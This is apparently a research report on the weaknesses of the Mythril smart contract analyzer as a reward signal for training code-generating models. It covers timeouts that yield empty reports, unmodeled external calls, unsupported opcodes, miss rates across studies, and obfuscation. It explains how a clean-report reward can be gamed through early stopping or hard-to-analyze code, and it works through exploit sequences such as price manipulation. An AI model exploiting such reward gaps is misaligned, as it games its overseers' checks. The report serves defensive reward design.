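| An error stopped the program | Error message in the log | Empty list, `success` false | 0 |

In the third row, the JSON entry comes from the 2018 complaint, and the text entry follows from how the program prints its reports.

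The exit code is the worst basis for a reward. Mythril returns 0, the conventional code for success, even if it can't compile the file or if it crashes. A script that checked only the exit code would therefore reward a contract that doesn't compile. A sensible reward also includes tests, which would catch that contract but not a valid one that crashes Mythril. The simple clean-report reward has the same weakness, because the `issues` list is also empty after an error. Requiring `success` to be true would fix this, but it wouldn't catch timeouts, because Mythril also sets `success` to true when a run times out.

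Mythril can also write its report as Markdown, which handles errors the same way as plain text, or as `jsonv2`. The documentation recommends `jsonv2` for connecting Mythril to other software because it matches the other tools in the now-closed MythX service. An error report in this format has no `success` flag, so checking for errors requires a different method. The report contains an empty list of issues, and the error message is in a log entry marked as hidden in the `meta` section.

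The output of the latest release, 0.24.8, is probably no more informative. lipibpp posted the one-line success message in February 2024, about a month before that release, and its wording matches the message in the old MixBytes log. A normal run on the tutorial's `Exceptions` contract reports two failed assertions. To check how 0.24.8 reports timeouts, a tester could run it on the same contract with an execution timeout too short to find either one. If the JSON has an empty list of issues, `success` is true and no other field records the timeout, the complaint from 2018 still applies.

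## What does Mythril assume about other contracts and unsupported instructions?

Mythril can only execute code that it has. Most useful contracts call others, for example to move tokens, look up a price or check a permission, and the code of those other contracts is often missing from the analysis. Ethereum also gains new instructions over time, which an older analyzer can't execute. Mythril fills these gaps with assumptions, which a longer time limit doesn't improve.

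### What happens at an external call

A contract makes an ordinary external call with the CALL instruction, which specifies the callee's address and passes gas, input data and optionally ether. The caller gets back return data and a flag for success or failure. One important variant, STATICCALL, prevents the callee from changing any storage, and Solidity uses it to call functions marked `view`. Another, DELEGATECALL, runs the callee's code on the caller's storage, which is how Parity's wallets used their shared library.

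Mythril first has to find the callee's code. According to Mythril's source code, it looks up a fixed address among the accounts it has already set up, including any contracts that the analyzed contract deployed. If it doesn't find the address there, it can load the code from a blockchain if the user has connected it to one. If the address is unknown, for instance because the caller supplies it, Mythril creates an account without any code.

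| Callee's code | Return value | Caller's storage | Callee's storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the analysis | Comes from running the code | Can change through DELEGATECALL or a call back | Continues from its current state |
| Loaded from the chain | Comes from running the code | Can change in the same ways | Starts with the values on the chain |
| Unknown | Any data, with success or failure | Unchanged | Not modeled |

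If Mythril has the callee's code, it runs that code as a nested transaction and then continues with the caller. Mythril sets the success flag to 1 whenever the nested run leaves return data. A callee that rejects a call with an error message also leaves return data, so Mythril may treat the rejection as a success.

If the called contract's code is unknown, Mythril treats the call as a plain ether transfer and represents the return data and success flag as new unknowns. It names the flag after the instruction's position in the bytecode. A loop that pays several people repeats the same instruction, so every payment in a transaction appears to share one flag, and Mythril can't explore the case where the first payment succeeds and the second fails.

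Most external calls in a training run would have an unknown callee, because a newly generated contract isn't on any chain. The contracts it depends on aren't either, unless the prompt refers to real ones.

### A permission check that can go wrong both ways

This vault asks another contract who may withdraw:

```solidity
interface Guard {
    function allowed(address who) external view returns (bool);
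}

contract Vault {
    Guard guard;
    constructor(Guard g) payable { guard = g; }

    function withdraw() public {
        require(guard.allowed(msg.sender));
        payable(msg.sender).transfer(address(this).balance);
    }
}
```

The guard's address is a constructor argument, so Mythril has no code for it. Mythril therefore assumes `allowed` can return anything, and the solver picks "true" for the attacker. Mythril should report that anyone can take the money. If the guard admits only the owner, this is a false alarm. If the guard has a function `setAllowed` that lets anyone add themselves to the list, the alarm is correct only by luck, because Mythril would have raised it for any guard.

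Loading the guard from the chain can instead make Mythril miss a real vulnerability. Mythril gives a loaded account fixed storage, so `allowed` returns false for an attacker who isn't currently on the list. The resulting clean report is correct for a sound guard, but with the unprotected guard the attacker can call `setAllowed` on the guard and then `withdraw` on the vault. Mythril doesn't explore this sequence because it sends transactions only to the contract under analysis, so it would return a clean report on a vault that anyone can empty.

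Similarly, if a lending contract gets its prices from an unknown contract, the solver can set a price to zero and produce a spurious theft of all the funds. If Mythril instead loads the price from the chain, it misses attacks that first move the price with a large trade.

Mythril misses the most when a contract uses DELEGATECALL to run code that Mythril doesn't have. That code could overwrite any slot in the caller's storage, but Mythril leaves the storage unchanged. Many contracts are proxies that forward nearly every call this way, so Mythril has little to analyze without the other contract's code.

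### The two modules for calls back into the contract

Reentrancy is an attack in which the callee calls back into the caller before the caller has finished, for example to withdraw again before the caller reduces the attacker's balance. Mythril doesn't simulate this attack because it treats the callee as an account without code, which can't call back. Instead, two detection modules look for conditions that make the attack possible.

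The external-call module checks only CALL instructions and adds the two conditions from Silva's question, on the call's gas and its destination. Mythril rates the issues this module reports as low severity. A plain ether transfer can't meet the gas condition, because it passes on at most 2,300 gas, which is too little for the recipient to do harm. But a function that pays its caller with `msg.sender.call` normally meets both conditions, however carefully the programmer has written it. The clean-report reward would therefore give 0 to many sound withdrawal functions.

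The state-change module looks for contracts that use their storage after an external call. According to Mythril's source, it works in three steps:

1. At a CALL, DELEGATECALL or CALLCODE (an older form of DELEGATECALL), it asks the solver whether the call can carry more than 2,300 units of gas and go to something other than the EVM's built-in functions.
2. It then asks whether the destination can be the attacker's address.
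3. If the contract later reads or writes storage, creates a contract or sends ether in the same transaction, the module records an issue. The severity is medium if the attacker can choose the destination and low otherwise.

The module's report recommends a reentrancy lock, a variable that the contract sets before the external call and clears afterwards. Clearing the lock writes to storage after the call, so, judging by the code, the module would flag a contract that uses the recommended lock.

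Neither module covers STATICCALL, so both ignore the vault's call to `allowed` and most price lookups. The state-change module can also miss ordinary reentrancy if a contract keeps its users' balances in a separate ledger contract. Suppose the contract pays a user and then calls the ledger to reduce the balance. If Mythril doesn't have the ledger's code and the ledger's address is a constant, the module finds no storage access after the payment, and Mythril would report only the low-severity warning about the payment.

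### Three cases from users

Lightrun's *Incorrect result when accessing mapping of a remote contract* describes a test with Mythril 0.22.30. The contract's function `kill(key)` sets the entry for `key` in a mapping to 1, then destroys the contract if the entry for 0xdeadbeef is above zero. Anyone can therefore destroy the contract by calling `kill(0xdeadbeef)`. Mythril found this call when the mapping was in the contract's own storage, although it added an unnecessary call before it.

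The user then moved the mapping to a second contract and ran Mythril on a local test chain. This time, Mythril printed only the unnecessary call, which doesn't destroy the contract. The result was the same when the user analyzed the source code instead or left storage unconstrained.

Mythril missed the real attack but reported something else, so the clean-report reward would still have been 0. It would explain this odd result if Mythril assumed that the other contract's mapping could return any number, because the solver then wouldn't need a particular key.

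A different fault could produce an empty report for the same contract. Consensys' *Issues* page for Mythril lists a complaint from February 27, 2024, that an external call does not change the callee's storage. If that happens here, Mythril runs the remote contract's code but does not save the new value. The next read still returns zero, so Mythril treats the branch that destroys the contract as unreachable.

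Lightrun's *Slightly wrong concrete transaction data in multi-tx & multi-contract (delegatecall) scenario* describes a 2018 case in which a wallet lets the first caller of `initWallet` become its owner, and the owner can destroy it. The wallet forwards unrecognized calls to a second contract by DELEGATECALL. That contract's function `abc` sets its first variable to false, but in the wallet's storage the same slot holds the flag `initialized`. An attacker can therefore call `abc` to reset the flag, `initWallet` to become the owner, and `kill` to destroy the wallet.

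Mythril reported the bug with on-chain loading and a limit of three transactions, but reported nothing without on-chain loading. The first call in its example attack had the wrong input, a single zero byte instead of the selector for `abc`. By August 2019, Mythril had stopped detecting the bug. The developer palkeo found that its pruning discarded transactions in which only the delegated code had written to storage, and began fixing this and several other faults. The wrong input didn't bother palkeo much, who argued that it was better to leave the input open and catch the bug.

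### An analyzer that runs both contracts

Analyzers at the time normally handled external calls imprecisely. *ETHBMC* (Frank, Aschermann and Holz, 2020) surveyed eight analyzers and found that only Mythril and Manticore, another symbolic executor, supported calls between contracts. When part of a call's input was unknown, Mythril replaced the whole input with new unknowns, while Manticore fixed the unknown parts to constants.

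ETHBMC copies the input byte for byte and runs the callee in a separate simulated machine. It then resumes the caller once for each way the callee can finish. It considers only callees that the user supplies or that it finds on the chain.

Frank and colleagues tested the tools on an earlier Parity hack, in which an attacker became the owner of other people's wallets and took about $30 million. They recreated one of the wallets as it was ten blocks before the attack. Mythril 0.20.0, which they had modified to load old blocks, reported no vulnerabilities, but ETHBMC found two ways to exploit the wallet. The wallet's code also hashes and copies input of unknown length, so external calls may not be the only reason Mythril missed these exploits.

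A further experiment measured how much modeling calls contributes. ETHBMC reanalyzed the vulnerable contracts from the first part of the blockchain scan with some of its features turned off. It flagged 2,803 contracts without calls to other contracts and 2,856 with them, a small gain of 1.89% for a difficult feature. But the result provides little evidence about contracts that rely on external prices, because the contracts tested were on the chain by November 2017, before most of today's lending and exchange protocols existed, and ETHBMC looked only for theft of ether, hijacked control flow and self-destruction.

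Mythril has improved since the survey. In the later source, it keeps unknown input bytes if it can tell where in memory they start, and assumes 320 bytes if it doesn't know the length. UCSB SecLab's *module greed.memory.partial_concrete_storage*, part of the newer symbolic executor greed, takes a contract's initial storage from the chain at any block the user chooses.

None of this helps much with two new contracts that depend on each other. Weyrich (2024), in *Advancing Symbolic Execution Tools with a Transient Storage Memory Model*, notes that Mythril can't analyze separate contracts together. The engine can run nested calls, but the user first has to deploy the callee or have the analyzed contract create it.

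### Instructions that Mythril can't execute

Mythril's engine handles each kind of EVM instruction with a separate function. If an instruction has no function, the engine raises a `NotImplementedError` and can't continue along that path. Any bug further along the path is missing from the report, and if every path reaches such an instruction, the list of issues is empty.

Ethereum's Cancun upgrade in March 2024 made this a practical concern by introducing transient storage, which works like ordinary storage but is cleared after each transaction. Each access costs 100 gas, compared with up to 20,000 for ordinary storage, so transient storage is attractive for reentrancy locks. Solidity 0.8.24 added support for its two instructions, TLOAD and TSTORE, and for MCOPY, which copies data within memory (Solidity, 2024).

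Programmers initially had to request these instructions explicitly in low-level code. Version 0.8.25 made Cancun the default target and began using MCOPY to copy byte arrays, according to Solidity (2024). An ordinary contract that copies a string can therefore contain MCOPY even if its programmer did not request it.

Mythril's published source has no function for TLOAD, TSTORE or MCOPY. That source may be older than the latest release, so anyone building a reward should test the release directly. One test is to copy a byte array just before the assertion in `assert3`, confirm that the bytecode contains MCOPY, and see whether Mythril still finds 23. If it doesn't, compiling for an older EVM version avoids MCOPY, but contracts that use transient storage will then fail to compile. A missing TLOAD would be especially damaging for functions with a transient lock, because they check the lock in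 their first few instructions and Mythril would stop before reaching the rest.

Weyrich added transient storage to Mythril 0.24.5 and extended two detection modules to cover it. In one test contract, a function stores its input in transient storage, and a second function pays out the balance if the stored value is 42. The extended Mythril found the attack. It correctly reported nothing for another contract that would be vulnerable only if transient storage persisted into the next transaction.

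The extension misses one kind of bug by design. Mythril models ordinary storage so that the solver can determine when two unknown positions are equal. For the extension, Weyrich used a simpler, faster lookup table that treats two different unknowns as different positions. One test contract writes 123 to one caller-chosen position, reads from another, and pays out if it finds 123. An attacker can trigger the payout by choosing the same position twice, but Mythril doesn't detect this.

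For a broader comparison, Weyrich took 14 of Mythril's example files and replaced every ordinary storage instruction with its transient counterpart. The reports matched for 12 files. In the other two, the transient version lacked some arithmetic warnings, which Weyrich judged to be false alarms. Analysis time for one contract fell from 359 to 151 seconds. However, the examples were written for ordinary storage, so they are a weak test of how well the lookup table would handle real uses of transient storage.

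Mythril also supports some instructions only in part. When a contract hashes data of unknown length, Mythril constrains the length to 64 bytes, so it doesn't analyze any other length. When a contract copies input to an unknown position in memory, Mythril skips the copy. When a jump's destination depends on the input, Mythril ends the path. It records the skipped copy only in its debug log and doesn't log the restriction on hashes at all.

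An old version of hevm, another symbolic executor, makes such gaps easier to detect. Its source code on Hackage, an archive of Haskell packages, has separate error types for unrecognized instructions, unexpected unknown values and solver timeouts. A reward script could use these to tell an unsupported instruction from a formula that took too long to solve.

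## How often does a clean report hide a real bug?

Most studies of Mythril publish its detection rate, the share of known bugs it finds. A reward designer instead needs the share of clean reports that hide a bug, which depends on the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of contracts that are vulnerable.

Suppose a generator writes 100 contracts, of which 30 are vulnerable. The analyzer catches 40% of the vulnerable contracts and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones:

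| | Flagged | Clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Safe | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Of the 74 contracts with clean reports, 18 have a bug, or about 24%. A contract picked at random has a 30% chance of being vulnerable, so a clean report lowers the risk only to about 24%. Of the 26 flagged contracts, 14 are safe.

If v is the share of contracts that are vulnerable, m the share of those that the analyzer misses, and f the share of safe contracts that it flags, then the share of clean reports that hide a bug is

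v·m / (v·m + (1 − v)·(1 − f))

Stopping early can raise m and lower f because it can leave both real bugs and false alarms unreported. If a shorter time limit halved both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in this example, 87 contracts would get clean reports, and 24 of those contracts (28%) would have a bug. The average reward would rise from 0.74 to 0.87 even though the contracts were the same.

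The result also depends heavily on v. With 5 vulnerable contracts instead of 30, only about 4% of clean reports would hide a bug, so error rates from one set of contracts don't apply to another. *Program Analysis for High-Value Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which even analyses whose alarms are 90% correct across all contracts raise mostly false alarms on contracts that hold money.

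### Tests on contracts with known bugs

In the study that introduced the SmartBugs testing framework, Durieux and Abreu (2019), in *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts*, ran nine tools on 69 contracts with 115 known bugs. The time limit was 30 minutes. Mythril found 31 of the bugs, or 27%, which was the best result of the nine:

| Bug class | Found by Mythril |
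|---|---|
| Arithmetic overflow | 15 of 22 |
| Reentrancy | 5 of 8 |
| Unchecked result of a low-level call | 5 of 12 |
| Front running (profiting from the order of transactions) | 2 of 7 |
| Access control | 4 of 19 |
| Denial of service | 0 of 7 |
| Manipulated block times | 0 of 5 |
| Other | 0 of 3 |
| Predictable randomness and badly padded addresses | 0 of 32 |

None of the nine tools found any bugs in the last row. Without that row, Mythril's detection rate is 37%.

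Mythril must have missed most of these bugs because it lacked a suitable check or because its other limits cut off the search. The 30-minute limit wasn't the cause, because only Manticore ever reached it. The contracts were also short, averaging 55 lines.

Ghaleb and Pattabiraman (2020), in *How Effective are Smart Contract Analysis Tools?*, point out that about half of these contracts came from a registry that Mythril's own team maintained, so the 27% may make Mythril look better than it is. They avoided this problem by inserting bugs with their own program, SolidiFI. It added vulnerable code at every suitable location in 50 real contracts of 39 to 741 lines, one bug class at a time. They then ran Mythril 0.21.20 with a limit of 15 minutes for each contract and class.

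Mythril missed 4,137 (52%) of the 8,033 bugs in the six classes it covers. The share it missed ranged from 31% for unprotected payments to 70% for arithmetic overflow. The researchers also tried to exploit 30 bugs that at least one of the tested tools had missed, and all 30 attempts worked.

However, the 52% is a rate per bug, while the clean-report reward scores whole contracts. Each test file contained about 27 inserted bugs, and Mythril would have to miss all of them to return a clean report. A generated contract might contain only one or two bugs, so the rate per bug is probably the better guide for such contracts. But the inserted functions add paths, which may have made the test contracts harder to analyze than ordinary ones.

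*Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Smart Contracts* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reused the SolidiFI contracts in a larger benchmark of 788 files and 10,394 bugs. Even with an hour per file, Mythril 0.23.15 found only 618 of the bugs, or 6%.

Part of the drop comes from bug types that Mythril doesn't check for, since the benchmark covers 40 types. But Mythril also did much worse on types it does cover. One is the use of `tx.origin` to check permissions, which lets an attacker act through a victim who calls a malicious contract. Mythril found 18% of these bugs in the larger benchmark and 67% in the SolidiFI test, although most of the bugs were the same.

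Much of this difference probably comes from how the studies handled timeouts. Ghaleb and Pattabiraman stopped runs at the limit and kept any bugs the tool had reported. Li and colleagues listed 193 of Mythril's 788 runs (24%) as timeout failures. If an outside timer killed these runs before Mythril printed a report, every bug in those files would count as missed. The studies also used different versions of Mythril and different rules for matching reports to bugs.

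### What happens to unfinished runs in the statistics

di Angelo, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Automated Weakness Detection in Ethereum Bytecode*, ran 12 tools on 248,328 contracts, chosen to represent all 48 million that users had deployed on Ethereum by January 2022. Each run had 30 minutes. Mythril 0.22.32 reported no findings for 112,510 contracts, or 45%. The researchers didn't know which contracts were really vulnerable, so the study gives no miss rate.

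Only 2,620 of the Mythril runs (1%) count as timeouts, which is surprisingly few for such a slow tool:

| Tool | Average run | Recorded timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythril | 670 s | 2,620 |
| eThor | 574 s | 71,290 |
| teEther | 572 s | 52,250 |

The testing framework set Mythril to stop shortly before the 30-minute limit so that it could print its report in time. eThor and teEther have no such option, so the framework had to kill them. Tens of thousands of Mythril's ordinary-looking reports may therefore come from runs that stopped early. Only 3% of its reports without findings came with a recorded error or failure.

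The same study offers some reassurance about noise in the reward, since Mythril's findings differed within at most 1% of 620 groups of nearly identical contracts. Mythril also flagged more than 90% of contracts in one early period but fewer than 40% of the newest. The researchers suggest that newer contracts may be safer, but the drop could also be because contracts had become harder to analyze.

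*All Your Tokens are Belong to Us* (2024) studies a bug in which a function accepts another contract's address from its caller without checking it. The paper presents a detector, AVVerifier, and compares it with a version of Mythril that was given the same detection rules. Both tools ran on 20 contracts, 10 of them vulnerable, with a 10-minute limit.

Mythril timed out on 8 of the 20. It finished 6 of the vulnerable contracts and found the bug in 3, so the paper gives it a miss rate of 50%. That figure leaves out the 4 vulnerable contracts that it didn't finish. If the timeouts produce clean reports, as they would under the clean-report reward, the results look worse:

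| Treatment of timeouts | Vulnerable contracts missed | Clean reports | Clean reports that hide the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3 of 6 (50%) | 9 | 3 (33%) |
| Counted as clean | 7 of 10 (70%) | 17 | 7 (41%) |

The researchers also ran the tools on 369 real contracts that AVVerifier had flagged. The modified Mythril timed out on 42 of them and found the bug in 16 of the 317 vulnerable contracts that it finished, or 5%. This test favors AVVerifier, since it excludes any contract whose bug AVVerifier had missed. But Mythril missed the bug in the other 301 vulnerable contracts it finished, so discarding the runs that timed out wouldn't have made the remaining clean reports trustworthy.

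### Does a larger contract take too long?

The timeout rates don't line up neatly with the time limits:

| Study | Time limit | Mythril runs that hit it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *All Your Tokens are Belong to Us*, test set | 10 min | 8 of 20 (40%) | Left out |
| *All Your Tokens are Belong to Us*, real contracts | 10 min | 42 of 369 (11%) | Left out |
| Ghaleb and Pattabiraman | 15 min | Some | Bugs found so far count |
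| Durieux and Abreu | 30 min | None | Bugs found so far would count |
| di Angelo and colleagues | 30 min | 2,620 of 248,328 (1%) | Recorded separately |
| Li and colleagues | 60 min | 193 of 788 (24%) | Failed runs, bugs apparently missed |

The shortest time limit has the highest rate, but the one-hour limit has the second highest. Which contracts each study chose and how it stopped its runs seem to matter more than the length of the limit.

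These totals don't show how the timeout rate changes with contract size. The closest evidence comes from Ghaleb and Pattabiraman, who found that Mythril missed more bugs in large contracts and attributed this to the growing number of paths. Raising the time limit from 15 to 30 minutes didn't help Mythril find more bugs. Path explosion would explain this, because if each further branch can double the work, doubling the time lets the engine explore only a little further.

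The runs on real contracts in *All Your Tokens are Belong to Us* suggest the same. Those that finished took 34 seconds on average, while 42 others hadn't finished after 600 seconds. If most contracts finish within a minute or not at all, a moderately longer limit would let few more finish.

Li and colleagues removed the limit for Manticore on 260 of the SolidiFI contracts. After three weeks, Manticore had finished 36 of them and found no new bugs.

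Contract size alone is also a poor predictor of whether an analysis will finish. Ethereum limits a contract to 24 kilobytes of bytecode, which is tiny compared with most software. But in *Universal Scalability in Declarative Program Analysis (with Choice-Based Combination Pruning)* (2025), another path-sensitive analyzer ran out of memory or exceeded 25 minutes on 57 of 744 contracts (8%). Limiting the combinations it considered reduced the failures to 7, so the number of combinations was the main obstacle. Even a short contract can contain many combinations without deliberate obfuscation.

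### The newest comparisons

*Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* compared analyzers on 653 real contracts and three bug classes, with a limit of 900 seconds. Mythril missed between 70% and 89% of the vulnerable contracts, depending on the class. Its average run took 492 seconds in one class and 664 in another, so many runs presumably reached the limit. The researchers compared each run's findings with the known bugs, so a timeout with no findings probably counts as a miss.

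The published averages are detailed enough to work out how many clean reports hid a bug in two of the classes. They fit together only if about 71% of the contracts were vulnerable in the first class and 40% in the second:

| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable contracts | 71% | 40% |
| Share of those that Mythril missed | 69.5% | 88.9% |
| Safe contracts flagged | 4.5% | 0% |
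| Contracts without an alarm for this class | 77% | 96% |
| Share of those that hide the bug | 64% | 37% |

Mythril detected more of the bugs in the first class, but its clean reports were less trustworthy there because so many of the contracts were vulnerable. A good generator would write fewer vulnerable contracts, so a smaller share of its clean reports would hide one of these bugs.

The table covers one bug class at a time, but the clean-report reward is 0 if Mythril raises any alarm. Some contracts whose real bug Mythril missed would therefore still get 0 because of an unrelated alarm. In the two large surveys of deployed contracts, Mythril flagged 48% and 55% of contracts for at least one issue, so about half would have received a clean report.

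On reentrancy, Mythril tends to raise false alarms rather than miss bugs. *Open-World Assertion Checking for Smart Contracts via Game Semantics* (2025) tested it on 23 vulnerable and 23 safe contracts, and it flagged 21 of each. This fits the broad conditions in Mythril's two reentrancy modules.

Mythril timed out on one contract, `spank_chain`, in both sets. The study counted the timeout on the vulnerable version as a missed bug. Under the clean-report reward, nearly all 46 contracts would score 0, but both versions of `spank_chain` could score 1 if the timeouts produced empty issue lists.

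Ahmad and colleagues also found that unmodified Mythril raised 102 false alarms on 40 contracts labeled as safe, or about 2.5 per contract.

The latest release did no better at detecting predictable randomness. *A Risk-Stratified Benchmark Dataset for Bad Randomness (SWC-120) Vulnerabilities* (2026) ran Mythril 0.24.8 on 76 contracts with a 120-second limit, and Mythril missed the bug in all 56 vulnerable ones. The short limit might have contributed, but the researchers blame missing detection patterns. Slither's results support their explanation, since it doesn't need to explore paths and also missed every vulnerable contract in its test.

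### Contracts written by language models

In *Vulnerability Assessment of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts in Ethereum*, Vella, Cinà and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder write contracts from similar prompts and checked them with Slither and Mythril. They describe 250 contracts in total, though their percentages imply about 250 for each model. After the researchers fixed minor errors by hand, 36% of GPT-4's contracts and 16% of DeepSeek-Coder's still didn't compile.

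Mythril had 20 minutes per contract and reported these issues:

| Issue | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 34 | 83 |
| Use of block time or number | 7 | 27 |
| Unprotected ether withdrawal | 5 | 6 |
| Others | 18 | 14 |
| Total | 64 | 130 |

Reentrancy accounts for 60% of the reports. Given how often Mythril flags safe contracts for reentrancy, many of these could be false alarms.

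The study reports that most of GPT-4's compilable contracts were secure, but it didn't check the clean reports against known bugs. It warns that the time limit may have affected the results, and its figures suggest that this is a serious concern. It puts the total runtime for 250 contracts at about 80 hours, or about 19 minutes per contract. Either nearly every run used almost all of its 20-minute limit, in which case many of the clean reports would come from unfinished analyses, or the 80 hours is a rough upper estimate.

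*Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan, 2026) tested contracts from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that they usually compiled and did what the prompt asked, but often had severe security flaws. Such contracts would pass the reward's tests, so only the analyzer could catch them. The results describe only a possible starting point for training, because newer models may make fewer of these mistakes and neither study trained its models on the analyzer's reports.

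### Bugs that more time would not reveal

A longer time limit helps only if Mythril has a check for the bug. *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (2023) compared the abilities of several tools, including Mythril, with 127 real attacks on financial contracts. The tools had checks for the kinds of bug behind 32 of the attacks and could have detected 11 of them. A longer time limit would not have helped with the other 95, because the tools had no checks for bugs such as missing business logic or price manipulation.

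Price manipulation can work even if every contract follows its code exactly. Suppose an exchange holds 100 ether and 100,000 tokens, and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. The price of a token is 100 / 100,000 = 0.001 ether. A lending contract uses this price and lets people borrow up to half the value of the tokens they deposit. Ignoring fees, an attacker could proceed as follows:

1. They pay 900 ether into the exchange and receive 90,000 tokens. The exchange now holds 1,000 ether and 10,000 tokens, so the price has risen to 0.1 ether.
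2. They deposit 20,000 tokens with the lender, which values them at 2,000 ether, and borrow 1,000.
3. They sell the other 70,000 tokens back to the exchange for 875 ether.

The attacker has spent 900 ether and received 1,875, for a profit of 975 if they never repay the loan. The lender holds 20,000 tokens that were worth 20 ether before the attack. Mythril's Ether Thief module can flag ether leaving a contract, but it can't distinguish a loan against good collateral from one against collateral with an inflated price. If the lender paid out tokens instead of ether, the module wouldn't apply.

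Mistakes in business logic can be much simpler. A savings contract that should pay 5% interest a year might pay 5% a month because the programmer divided by the wrong number. Every path could end normally, with nothing for a general-purpose module to flag. Mythril could check the interest only if someone wrote the intended limit into the contract as an assertion.

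## Can code be made harder to analyze without changing what it does?

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand, usually to protect trade secrets. Anyone can download a contract's bytecode from Ethereum, so trading firms obfuscate their contracts to hide their strategies. Scammers do it to hide where the money goes. *Understanding and Characterizing Obfuscated Funds Transfers in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2025) describes seven ways of hiding a transfer and presents a tool that ranks contracts by how heavily obfuscated they are.

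Research on obfuscation is the best evidence about which kinds of complexity stop an analyzer and how much overhead they add, although a code generator could write hard-to-analyze contracts without trying to hide anything.

### Complicated code and code that is hard to analyze

Suppose a function checks ten conditions in a row. If all ten compare the same number with different limits, the limits divide the possible numbers into 11 ranges, so the function has at most 11 paths. If each condition tests a separate input, the function has 2^10 = 1,024 paths. The two versions look about equally complicated to a reader.

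A reward designer has to distinguish apparent complexity, which makes code hard to read, from analytic complexity, which makes more work for the analyzer. Code is analytically complex if it has many paths or if its path conditions take the solver a long time to solve.

Feng and Saha (2025), in *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, give an example of the apparent kind, in which an obfuscator replaces `a + 1` with `(a * 4 + 4) / 4`. The new version looks odd, but it adds no paths, and solvers handle multiplication by a constant fairly easily. (In a contract it would also behave differently for very large numbers, because `a * 4` can overflow.)

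Counting lines won't separate the two kinds. *Predicting the Resilience of Obfuscated Code Against Symbolic Execution Attacks*, by Banescu, Collberg and Pretschner, looks for the program features that matter most and uses them to predict how long symbolic execution will take.

### Disguised contracts that Mythril still flagged

In *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025) ran the obfuscator BiAn on 67 contracts with known vulnerabilities. They used layout obfuscation, which removes comments and replaces names with gibberish, and data-flow obfuscation, which changes how a contract stores and handles its values. Mythril still detected vulnerabilities in all 67. In two cases it did so only from the source code, not the bytecode, which the researchers think might be related to compiler optimization.

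Layout obfuscation makes little difference to Mythril because the compiler discards comments and variable names. In the other 65 contracts, Mythril reported additional failed assertions, possibly because BiAn replaces constants with array lookups. Solidity checks that each lookup stays within the array, and Mythril may report a failure of this check as a failed assertion. The clean-report reward would discourage this kind of obfuscation, since extra alarms mean a score of 0.

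*Following Devils' Footprint* (2025) describes a similar test of a different bytecode analyzer on 20 contracts used in attacks. Layout and data-flow obfuscation didn't stop that analyzer either.

Mythril did much worse in *BiAn* (2023), for which Zhang, Yu and colleagues obfuscated 1,000 vulnerable contracts. Mythril's detection rate fell by more than half, or to zero, for five classes of bug. The researchers also obfuscated the control flow, meaning the order in which the code runs, and the average number of paths rose by 174%.

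Yang and colleagues left out control-flow obfuscation because they found that BiAn's version didn't work. xf97's *BiAn* page on GitHub lists it as a feature that a collaborator will develop. However, the 2023 paper links to a different repository and may have used a newer version. Control flow is therefore a likely but not certain explanation for the different results.

Path explosion probably isn't the whole explanation, because an increase of 174% is small. Adding two independent yes/no decisions to every path would increase the number of paths by 300%. The obfuscated contracts also had about as many paths as 109 randomly chosen real contracts, and sometimes more. The original test contracts were unusually simple, so Mythril's poor results may partly reflect how it performs on contracts of ordinary complexity.

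### The Destroyer Inu theft

On July 1, 2024, an attacker stole 22 ether, then worth about $51,000, from an obfuscated trading bot. A trading bot is a contract that holds tokens and trades them automatically when its owner spots an opportunity.

The bot used `tx.origin` to accept calls only in transactions that its owner had started. The attacker created a token called Destroyer Inu and lured the owner into trading it. During the trade, the token's contract called the bot. The owner had started the transaction, so the bot accepted the call and sent its own tokens to the attacker.

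According to Yang and colleagues, Mythril reported the misuse of `tx.origin` as a low-severity issue but missed the theft that this misuse made possible. After checking the owner, the bot reads a position in its code from the transaction's input and jumps there. Mythril ends a path at such a jump, so it presumably never reached the code that transfers the tokens.

The clean-report reward would give this bot 0 because of the low-severity issue. A graded reward would give it nearly full marks, although an attacker could take all its tokens.

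Yang and colleagues note that compiler optimizations in Vyper and Huff, two alternatives to Solidity, can also obfuscate bytecode unintentionally. Of the 50,000 most active contracts on Ethereum, 7,328 had no published source code. The researchers classed 4.2% of these as obfuscated because a static analyzer could reach less than 90% of each contract's code. This measure doesn't distinguish deliberate obfuscation from accidental obfuscation.

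### What 6,554 trading bots show

Yang and colleagues built a tool called SKANF to analyze such contracts. It works in three stages:

1. The EVM allows jumps only to positions that the bytecode marks as valid destinations. SKANF lists these positions and replaces each computed jump with an explicit choice among them.
2. It starts symbolic execution from the contract's past transactions, which already lead through the complicated code to a token transfer. It then looks for parts of the input that an attacker could change.
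3. It tries to build a complete attack and runs it on a local copy of the blockchain.

The researchers ran SKANF on 6,554 trading bots. It found 1,046 vulnerable bots and built working attacks on 394 of them. The attacks could have taken about $10.6 million at the bots' highest past balances, or about $566,000 at their June 2025 balances.

The published totals imply that 245 of the 770 obfuscated bots (32%) were vulnerable, compared with 801 of the 5,784 others (14%). The obfuscated bots clearly weren't safer, though this doesn't prove that obfuscation causes bugs.

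The second stage mattered even for bots without control-flow obfuscation. When SKANF didn't use past transactions, it found 738 vulnerable bots, 308 fewer than when it did, and 264 of the bots it missed had no such obfuscation. Plain symbolic execution can therefore fail on ordinary trading code. SKANF ran out of time in 54% of the missed cases and wrongly classified the path as impossible in the rest. A newly generated contract has no past transactions, but a designer could use the inputs from its tests instead.

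ETHBMC, the analyzer that runs both contracts in a call, found no vulnerabilities in the bots. It explored less than a quarter of the code in about 36% of them and had solver timeouts in about 27%.

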